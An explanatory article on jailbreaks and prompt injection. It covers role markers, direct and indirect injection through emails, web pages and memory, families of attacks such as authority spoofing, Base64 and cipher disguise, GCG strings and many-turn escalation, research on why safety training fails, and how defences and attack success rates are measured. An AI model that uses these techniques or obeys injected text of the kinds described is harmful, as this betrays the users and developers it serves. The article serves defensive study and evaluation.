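# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection: How They Attack Instruction Boundaries and How Defences Are Tested

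## What an instruction boundary is and who attacks it

An instruction boundary is a limit on what a large language model may do or whose instructions it may follow. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, build them into chatbots, search engines and email assistants, and set limits on them. For example, a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent, no matter who asks. A shop's chatbot should follow the shop's instructions, but not instructions on a stranger's web page.

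People attack these limits mostly with words. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to get a model to do what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intent of the person or application it serves. The two overlap, and many writers use the names interchangeably, but they usually involve different attackers and victims, and a defence against one can fail to stop the other.

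Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through tools, in this case a program that reads and sends mail. One message, from an address she has never seen, contains a line telling the assistant to forward her signed contract to someone outside. She did not write that line and would not want the assistant to obey it. Companies already sell assistants of this kind. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps their users connect.

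### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes a conversation, software splits the text into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the inbox case, the sequence starts with the model maker's settings, followed by the developer's message, which describes the email assistant and its tools, and then the user's request. The model responds by calling the mail program. The application runs the call, appends all twenty emails to the sequence as a new message, and runs the model again. The stranger's line now comes after the user's request in the same sequence.

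Applications mark the parts with roles. OpenAI (2025) published the harmony format, on which it trained its gpt-oss models. One special token opens each message, a short header gives the role, a second special token marks where the content starts, and a third ends the message. The format has five roles, which OpenAI ranks in this order when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A ranking like this, taught in training, is called an instruction hierarchy. The application writes the role labels itself, so the twenty emails arrive correctly marked as tool output.

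The role marker labels the text accurately, but it doesn't enforce anything. When an operating system marks a file as read-only, it blocks any attempt to write to the file, whereas a role marker is only a few more of the tokens from which the model computes the next one. In training, the model has picked up a tendency to obey text that follows a user marker and to treat text that follows a tool marker as information, but this tendency can fail. In its harmony guide, OpenAI makes the same point about the layout of answers. Describing the desired layout in the prompt only influences the model. To guarantee the layout, the developer has to write a grammar and enforce it with code while the model generates.

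Roles began as a way to get language models to answer users, not as a security measure. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how early models continued whatever text they received, so a model given a sum might produce another sum instead of an answer. Users learned to type "User:" and "Assistant:" to make a reply the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers that users cannot insert, added more roles as products needed them, and came to rely on the markers to show how far the model should trust each part of its input.

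The same researchers measured how much the markers determine the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker enclosed a passage. Since the words never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in tool markers. If the markers determined the role, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. Across four models, it instead gave them a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output, which suggests that the models internally represent text that sounds like a user as the user's, even inside tool markers.

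This reading also predicts how often attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts by Ye and colleagues to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The largest models they probed had about 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger ones to future work.

### Two boundaries, two kinds of attacker

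Both boundaries appear in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The limits on content and conduct are hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break laws, or undermine the ranking of instructions.

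That ranking is the second boundary. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) put its own fixed rules at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions and then by guidelines that context can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages are at the bottom, under the heading "No Authority". An instruction in any of these has authority only if someone higher in the ranking has delegated it, so the line in the twentieth email has none.

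OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 but kept the division of powers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Both versions are targets, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec.

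Jailbreaks attack the limits on content and conduct. The attacker is the user, working in their own session, and a successful jailbreak gives them what they requested. The harm falls on other people, such as the targets of a weapon or a scam, and on the developer whose product was used.

Prompt injection attacks the limits on authority. In the inbox case, the attacker is anyone who can send an email, and the victim is the user, whose contract is forwarded without her knowledge. Forwarding a contract breaks no rule about content, and the assistant should have done it if she had asked. Whether the act is right depends on who asked for it, so a filter that looks for dangerous subject matter would not flag the email.

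Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, draw a related distinction between content failures, in which a chatbot says something harmful, and authorisation failures, in which an agent does something harmful. The distinction is useful but slightly too simple, because a jailbroken agent can do damage that its own user wants, and a prompt-injected chatbot can mislead its user with a false summary without using any tools.

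People in the field use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His own definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, depend on how an application builds its prompt. Injection requires someone to have joined trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking subverts the safety filters in the model itself. But the security vendor Pillar Security points out that two standard references, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a user's message that imitates a system prompt to get round a policy as both. A buyer whose supplier promises "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask which attacks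 it covers.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when it arrives in the user's turn and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result.

The first well-known attacks were direct. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, would abandon a translation and print a taunt if the passage it was translating contained instructions to do so. Warning the model in the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not help. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wrote about the examples the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection". In May of that year, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble had already reported the problem to OpenAI, and a Twitter user had coined the same phrase. Willison explained that the problem mattered commercially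 because developers were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users soon attacked the startup by making the bot recite its instructions and issue threats.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user writes the hostile text. They planted instructions where a model would later find them and tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. When a user opened the Bing sidebar in the Edge browser, text on the page could steer the chat even if the user couldn't see it. An attacker needed access only to something the system would read, not to the system itself. Greshake and colleagues also saw email assistants as targets, because they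 read strangers' messages, can see private data and can send mail. An assistant could also pass the hostile text on to the next inbox, as a computer worm does.

The person who sends a message did not always write it. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that slips a prompt into text as a visitor copies it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the injection arrives in the user's turn, although someone else wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues count this as a weakness in every defence that labels text by source, since nearly all of them assume the user's input is trustworthy.

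| Attack | Usual author | Route to the model | Limit under attack | Usual victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's turn | What the model may do | Third parties and the developer |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The user's turn | The application's authority over the user | The business running the application |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | An email, web page, file or tool result | The user's and application's authority over outside content | The user, and often the business too |

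### Getting past a boundary, or changing where it seems to lie

An attacker can try to get a hostile instruction past the rules without changing how the model understands them. The attacker may hide the instruction in code, inside an image, or deep in a long document, so that the model and any filter in front of it fail to recognise something they would otherwise have stopped.

The attacker can also make the request openly but lie about who is making it. The twentieth email might ask the assistant to forward the contract and claim to come from the user or from the company that runs the assistant, or it might state that the user approved the transfer last week. Crude claims like these have a measurable effect. Ye and colleagues wrapped one fixed command in 212 different framings and ranked them by how strongly the command registered as user text inside the model. Framings that declared the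 command to be the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. In its Spec, OpenAI addresses this tactic by instructing the model not to let lower-ranking text affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles, whether that text gives an order or makes a moral appeal.

An attack of this second sort can be described as "moving" the boundary, though this is not an established technical term. The attack changes only how the model interprets the conversation. The developer's rules and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The two kinds of attack therefore need different defences. Better recognition of disguised requests helps against smuggling, but it does little when the model correctly identifies a request to forward a contract and complies because it treats the request as the user's. Preventing this requires evidence of who is asking that an attacker cannot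 fake by writing more text. Many attacks combine the two approaches.

An instruction boundary is a rule about what ought to happen, so it also differs from a classifier's decision boundary, which describes how one trained program behaves. Many defences include a classifier that gives each input *x* a score *s*(*x*) and blocks the input if the score reaches a threshold *t*. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where *s*(*x*) = *t*, and engineers can shift it by retraining the classifier or choosing another threshold.

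If the threshold is 0.5 and the hostile email scores 0.9, the attacker might reword it until it scores 0.3. The email has then crossed the decision boundary, but it violates the instruction boundary as much as it did before. The classifier can also make the opposite error, a false positive. It might give a colleague's harmless note about sending the contract to a client a score of 0.6 and block it, even though the note belonged in the summary.

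### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless site looks up a customer by pasting the name a visitor typed directly into the text of a query. An attacker can type a name, then punctuation that marks its end, then a command of their own, such as one that deletes the table. The database runs the attacker's command along with the site's query.

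The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes a placeholder where the name will go and passes the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query before it fills in the name, so it treats the name as data whatever characters it contains. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with the remedies for older flaws, such as buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. In their reading, changes in structure solved these problems, rather than better recognition of malicious input.

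In his first post, Willison wished for something similar, a version of GPT-3 with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already offered a model with separate slots, and that injections placed in the data slot still worked on it. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added to the original post that the two-slot remedy looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

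Instructions are hard to separate from data in natural language because it lacks the formal rules that let an SQL parser decide whether each character belongs to a command or a value. "Send Dana the contract" can be an order in one message, a quotation in another and the text to summarise in a third. Narisetty and colleagues add that training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Researchers who have measured how well models separate instructions from data have found that they do it poorly.

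Role markers give a transcript's wrapping a grammar, so ordinary code can read a harmony transcript and report without error which characters came from the mail program. A database executes the structure it has parsed and treats the values as inert, but a language model computes its next token from everything in the sequence, including the emails. It has to, because it could not summarise an email whose words had no effect on its output.

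In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The inbox assistant fits this description because it has permission to send the contract, and the stranger, who doesn't, gets it to do so by asking. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.

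Researchers disagree about whether a model can be made to separate instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues hold that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model, so it has to happen outside. Ye and colleagues treat it as an unsolved problem of training and design, and ask how a model could come to represent the true source of its text instead of guessing from style. The evidence so far supports Ye and colleagues' more modest position. Without a grammar that distinguishes orders from data, a parser cannot sort them by the words alone, but a model could still reliably track where each token came from, since the application knows the source and can supply it. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed did not do this, so anyone running an email assistant now has to plan for it obeying an instruction in an email it reads. David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate that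 risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

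## The kinds of attack and what each one changes

A stranger can make an email assistant obey an instruction by smuggling it past the rules or by lying about who sent it. An attack can also work when the assistant identifies the sender correctly but treats forwarding a contract as part of writing the summary. A defence that stops one kind of attack may not stop the others, so anyone judging a defence needs a list of attacks to check it against.

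Attack names are a poor basis for classifying attacks, because one attack can have many names. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and found one of them, an optimisation method called GCG, under 29 different names. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, instead classified attacks by what an attacker can change in the text while keeping the request fixed. They list six things: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason given for complying, the situation in which the model judges the request, and the form of the response. They then sorted the 1,488 categories of 44 earlier schemes. Just over half fitted at least one of the six, and the rest described something else, such as the attacker's goal. No category required a seventh. They did this sorting themselves, and they treat six as an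 approximation that a new attack could overturn.

A defender can regroup attacks into seven families by the mistake they cause. Damianakis and Psounis would count long conversations and machine-made strings as ways of delivering or finding an attack rather than building one, but each leaves its own signs.

| Family | What the model misjudges | Use | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a higher authority | Who wrote the text | Both | Role markers, system notices or claims to be the user inside outside content |
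| Posing as a required step | What the user's task includes | Mostly injection | Recipients, destinations or tool calls that the request does not imply |
| Reframing the request | What the answer is for and which rules apply | Mostly jailbreaks | A persona, story or research purpose around a request for usable detail |
| Dictating the form of the answer | Whether it may refuse or ask first | Both | Compulsory opening words; bans on refusals, warnings or confirmation |
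| Disguising, encoding or splitting | Whether the content is something it should refuse or ignore | Both | Encoded passages, invisible characters, directions for decoding or reassembly |
| Optimised strings | Whether to comply, for no reason a reader can see | Both | Improbable character sequences; many near-identical queries |
| Many turns or many examples | Where the conversation is heading, or what is normal in it | Mostly jailbreaks | Gradual escalation; long stretches of invented dialogue |

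### Mistaking the writer or the task

An attacker can fake authority with formatting as well as with false claims in plain prose. The stranger's email might include text made to look like the end of the message and the start of a new user turn asking for the contract to be sent. Application code can strip or neutralise counterfeit markers, but it can't determine whether a claim in prose is true. For such claims, Damianakis and Psounis recommend checking the authority outside the prompt.

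An attacker can even borrow the model's own authority by forging its reasoning. Reasoning models write out private working before they answer and then rely on it. Ye and colleagues added forged working, in each target's style, to 313 harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52% of them, compared with at most 4% when the researchers asked plainly or used standard jailbreaks. Absurd arguments, such as that the colour of the user's shirt made the request acceptable, worked about as often as plausible ones. Rewriting the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so the models responded much more to the style than to the reasoning.

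An attacker can also make no attempt to disguise who wrote the text. The twentieth email might come openly from a stranger who says they can't confirm a meeting until a copy of the signed contract is sent to a certain address. The assistant goes wrong only if it treats sending the copy as part of dealing with the inbox. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classes an attack like this as task-preserving if the attacker intends the original task to succeed. The user gets a correct summary that doesn't mention that the contract was sent.

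Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 web pages in which a pop-up tells a browsing agent to prove it is human, sign in again or allow notifications. Real sites make the same requests, but here the button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls. Because the wording is harmless, a defender has to check what the agent is about to do and where the click leads.

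### Changing how the request looks

Jailbreakers often state a harmful request openly but put it in a different setting, such as a scene in a novel, a briefing for researchers, or an answer in the voice of a character who has no rules. Damianakis and Psounis separate fictional settings from real-world reasons such as urgency or research, though they concede that merging the two would make sense. Novelists and researchers send similar prompts for honest reasons, so a filter that blocks every role-play will produce many false positives. A mismatch between the setting and the detail requested is a better sign of an attack, since a thriller rarely needs exact quantities.

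Disguise puts harmful content in a form that the model can read but that its safety training or an outside filter doesn't cover. The attacker may use a cipher, a rare language, invisible characters or a picture in words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions that got past Anthropic's earlier filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a question through a long harmless text, such as a codebase, and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model replace revealing words in its answer with harmless ones, so that a filter reading only the answer finds nothing wrong. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

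An attacker can also split an instruction across emails. They might describe an outside address as the office archive in one email, then ask in another, a day later, for signed contracts to be sent to the archive. A detector that scores each email separately would probably pass both.

Some attack strings are generated by a program rather than written by a person. GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses a model's internal gradients to adjust a string of tokens until the model becomes likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The result is often gibberish, which a filter can catch by measuring how improbable the text is. Other optimisers produce readable prompts, which this filter is much less likely to catch.

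### Many turns, and a study of human attackers

An attacker can also spread a jailbreak over a conversation. Each message looks harmless and builds on the model's last answer, so a filter that checks messages one at a time finds no single request to block. In a related method, the attacker fills one long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers every request, hoping the model will continue the pattern.

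In 2024, most tests of defences used automated, single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced human red-teamers use an ordinary chat window to try to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each person had up to 30 minutes, and as many as three people could try the same behaviour, each starting from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a second person and OpenAI's GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful.

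The four defences protected versions of the same small open model, Llama 3 8B. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Defence | Method | Broken by people | Broken by any automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts internal activations associated with harmful output | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | Trains the model under disturbances to its internal activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
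| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | Closed system related to RR | 70.4% | 0%, from its developers' own tests |

The automated figure for CYGNET comes from a different set-up, so the two numbers in that row are not directly comparable. Even so, people broke CYGNET more often than they broke RR, although CYGNET had looked stronger against automated attacks.

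The study can't show how much of the gap came from conversation and how much from human ingenuity. The human attackers had several turns and could change their approach, whereas the automated attacks had one turn, although two of them could use the model's weights. About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, which suggests that the extra turns helped, but nobody tested the same people with a single message. The model was also small and had no filters around it, so the percentages can't be applied to current products. The narrower finding that has lasted is that a low success rate for single-message automated attacks did not predict how well a defence would resist a person in a conversation.

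### Where the text enters

Whether a line of text is an attack also depends on where it appears and what the user asked for, so a defender needs to know both, as well as the family of attack. Chang and colleagues point out that an instruction in a document to send a completed report somewhere becomes legitimate if the user told the assistant to do what the document says.

| Channel | Who can usually write to it | What to check |
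|---|---|---|
| User message | The user, and the authors of anything she pastes | Whether pasted text has a label of its own |
| Web page | The site, its commenters and advertisers | Hidden text and the real destinations of links |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Whether a stolen colleague's account would inherit trust |
| Document | Authors and editors | Comments, metadata and invisible characters |
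| Tool result | Whoever supplied the underlying data | Public input, such as bug reports or form entries |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher | Orders placed in the text that explains the tool |
| Stored memory | The user, or content the assistant once read | Where each entry came from |
| Image | Whoever made or altered it | Words in the picture, and alterations with no readable words |

Most of these channels carry no authority by default, but the authority of a tool description depends on its source. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of model makers' documents, tool definitions written by the developer rank high, while outside descriptions loaded through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) rank no higher than a web page. A defender therefore has to know which kind an application loads.

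Memory makes the source of an instruction especially hard to trace. The stranger's email could ask the assistant to remember that copies of all contracts go to a certain address. The assistant sends nothing that day, but weeks later it treats the rule as one of the user's stored preferences, and deleting the email no longer helps. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence which limits what untrusted content can do may work as designed and still fail to stop this attack, because the stored rule is no longer labelled untrusted. They recommend controls on what an assistant may write to memory and how it may reuse it.

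An attacker can also attach a condition to an injected instruction, so that an instruction in an invoice applies only when the user asks to pay that invoice. Some defences run the agent on a substitute task to see whether the content changes its behaviour. If the substitute task doesn't meet the condition, the instruction has no effect and the test misses the attack.

A filter that reads only text misses words in an image, which the model may follow as it would typed ones. An attacker can also steer the model by altering an image's pixels, without writing any instruction. Damianakis and Psounis leave these alterations out of their taxonomy, so a defender who relies on it for an agent that reads screenshots has to add them.

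### Using the families to check coverage

A defender can draw a grid with the attack families down one side and the channels along the other, then mark the cells that a test covers. The test result applies only to the marked cells, and many tests cover only a few. Damianakis and Psounis found that the agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences include only two to four of the six attack classes they define, and that none of the benchmarks contained a template built on role-play or fiction.

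Attackers use disguise and counterfeit structure more often when they face a live defence. In a sample of attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest against a simulated email assistant, 69% used some form of disguise, compared with 5% in the curated benchmarks, and 76% used counterfeit structure, such as fake role markers, compared with 35%. Only about 2% of contest submissions achieved their goal, so these shares show what attackers tried, not what worked.

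Attackers also combine families. At least half of the curated templates in Damianakis and Psounis's collection draw on two or more classes, and a defence that handles each technique alone may fail on the mixture. Chang and colleagues described attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, including whether the text is hidden, split, conditional or meant to persist in memory. Any two properties can combine in four ways, so all the pairs together give 144 combinations. Nine benchmarks together left 19 of these untested, including 15 of the 36 in which both properties take their less common value.

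To test whether such gaps matter, they then took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used agent benchmark, all of which had failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence. They rewrote each one so that it depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. When four defences were added one at a time, between 2.5% and 20% succeeded, depending on the defence. Each attack accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the sample is too small to rank the defences closely, but the results show that a perfect score on the original attacks concealed a weakness.

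A taxonomy of attack techniques can also help detect jailbreaks. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an experiment in which a prompt based on a taxonomy raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%.

### Why safety training leaves openings

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks succeed, and later researchers still start from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user might make a harmful request and demand that the answer begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The demand about the opening is harmless, so training favours obeying it. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation.

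Wei and colleagues tested whether instructions about how to word a reply could get GPT-4 to answer 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts when told to open with agreement, and to 6% when told to open with a plain greeting. It gave harmful answers to 25% when told not to use the usual language of refusal, and to none when those rules were reversed to encourage apologies and warnings.

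The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text in its initial training than in its safety training, so it gains abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. The clearest example is the ability to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-3.5 mostly could not understand requests written in Base64, but GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts when both request and answer were encoded.

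Attacks that combined techniques from both causes worked best. Under one combination, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 94% of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 81%. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play. It refused every request made with a popular role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4, but it was still vulnerable to the other families of attack.

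Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve either problem. The conflict between aims is part of the training objective, which penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour while it learns to refuse. Larger models also gain new abilities that safety training has to cover. They argued that safeguards have to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

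They could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) have since examined open models in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, and measured the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two. This difference is *r* for plain requests and *d* for the same requests inside a role-play. The score (*d* · *r*) / |*r*|² is near 1 if the original difference keeps its strength and near 0 if it disappears. In successful jailbreaks, across three model families, the difference stayed strong over the words of the request but weakened where the answer begins. The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer led to a refusal. The researchers restored refusals by reversing selected internal changes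 that the role-play had caused.

This fits competing objectives well. So does a finding by Deng and colleagues, which *SpecCloak* (2026) summarises. They found that some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, favour continuing the text and compete with heads related to safety.

*HARC* (2026) found that a role-play prompt suppressed the model's internal signal for refusal but left its signal for harm intact. An attack that automatically rewords requests suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and one that disguises requests as code suppressed both. Under the role-play and rewording attacks, both signals came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, but too late to change the answer. A separate monitor that checks the answer as it is written could still use them.

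The two causes therefore still describe what training leaves undone, but they don't correspond to two mechanisms inside the model. They also explain jailbreaks better than prompt injections, which often contain no forbidden request. A better explanation for injections is Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking from style.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a question, solve it and disguise the answer makes more mistakes than one that answers plainly. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed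 about half.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already found such losses in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions, including mathematics, so they could check the jailbroken answers against known solutions. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This might reassure a defender, since an attacker gains little from wrong instructions.

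The difference between 32.3% and 49% matters because an attacker doesn't have to use the average jailbreak and can keep looking for one that works while reducing the model's performance less. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find such jailbreaks, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that they exist. The paper tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

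This is partly because stronger models can read ciphers that weaker ones can't. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) had warned that attacks using ciphers and rare languages might become more dangerous for this reason. Wei and colleagues saw the same change with Base64 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance in some cases. Across all the models, they lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to lower scores more. In a preliminary experiment on an agent task, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average, so an attacker who wants long, many-step work from a model may still get much worse results.

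Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the most effective attack in the study, reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. It searches automatically for text to place in front of a question, and it got 92 to 100% of test exchanges past Anthropic's classifier. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text misleads the classifier but leaves the question readable, so the model can ignore the addition and answer normally. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when arguing that the model is safe. A defender who still relies on this has to measure the reduction again for each new model, using the attack that reduces capability the least.

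## Choosing what to measure

Before attacking a defence, a tester has to decide which kind of attacker to imitate and what counts as a success. These choices can greatly change the result. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic tested prompt injections against the model while it operated a computer. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. For the later Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic tested the older model again with a stronger automated attacker, which succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios.

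### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. The goal should be something a tester can check. In the inbox case, it might be to make the mail program send the signed contract to an address the user never named. The tester also has to decide whether the attack counts as a success if the assistant mentions sending the contract in its summary, since the user could then react.

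Jailbreak goals are harder to define. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares jailbreaks with the attacks on image classifiers studied in older research, where the attacker wanted a wrong label and could change each pixel by no more than a small, fixed amount. A jailbreak can use any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Some successes are also trivial. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets harmful output but learns nothing new.

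The attacker's access determines which methods are available. An attacker with the model's weights can run an optimiser such as GCG or retrain the model to stop refusing. An attacker who sees output scores, such as a filter's numerical rating, can tell whether a failed prompt came closer to working than the last one. An attacker who sees only outputs has to learn from answers and refusals. Someone who sends an email containing malicious instructions may not even see the assistant's response, but can open an account with the same assistant and practise on it.

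Testers must also decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design and can write to at least one untrusted channel, but can't change the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. This is a sensible default, because most of the twelve published defences in one study failed against attacks designed for them.

An attacker's budget covers attempts, computing power, money and expert time. In the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the target system's details, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The risk of detection is less of a safeguard against mass attacks, because someone who sends the same email to 10,000 inboxes gets up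 to 10,000 attempts without trying any victim twice.

### Three success rates

Suppose a tester has *N* test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and makes *n* attempts on each. Let *c*ᵢ be the number of successes on case *i*, and let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Attack success rate | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | (*c*₁ + … + *c*_N) / (*N* × *n*) | The chance that a single attempt works |
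| Per test case | (number of cases with *c*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *N* | The share of cases broken at least once in *n* attempts |
| Within *k* attempts | Average over cases of 1 − C(*n* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) | The share of cases broken in *k* attempts, for any *k* up to *n* |

The last formula equals the per-attempt rate when *k* is 1 and the per-case rate when *k* is *n*. It treats attempts as interchangeable, so if the attacker learns from each failure, the tester should instead count the cases broken in the first *k* attempts.

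Two systems can have the same per-attempt rate and very different per-case rates. Anthropic tested Opus 5, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, using 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts and 0.54% of computer-use attempts. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, but all the computer-use successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one scenario of 14. The attackers also differed, since Anthropic had optimised the coding attacker on earlier models and the computer-use attacker directly against the test cases.

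The threat model should determine which measure to use. If an attacker sends one message to thousands of people and needs it to work on only a few, the per-attempt success rate is a suitable measure. The success rate within *k* attempts is more suitable when the attacker wants one company's contract and will keep trying.

The measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on the same coding scenarios with and without probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. With the probes, the per-attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. These differences are small enough to be chance, so neither figure alone shows whether the probes helped or hurt.

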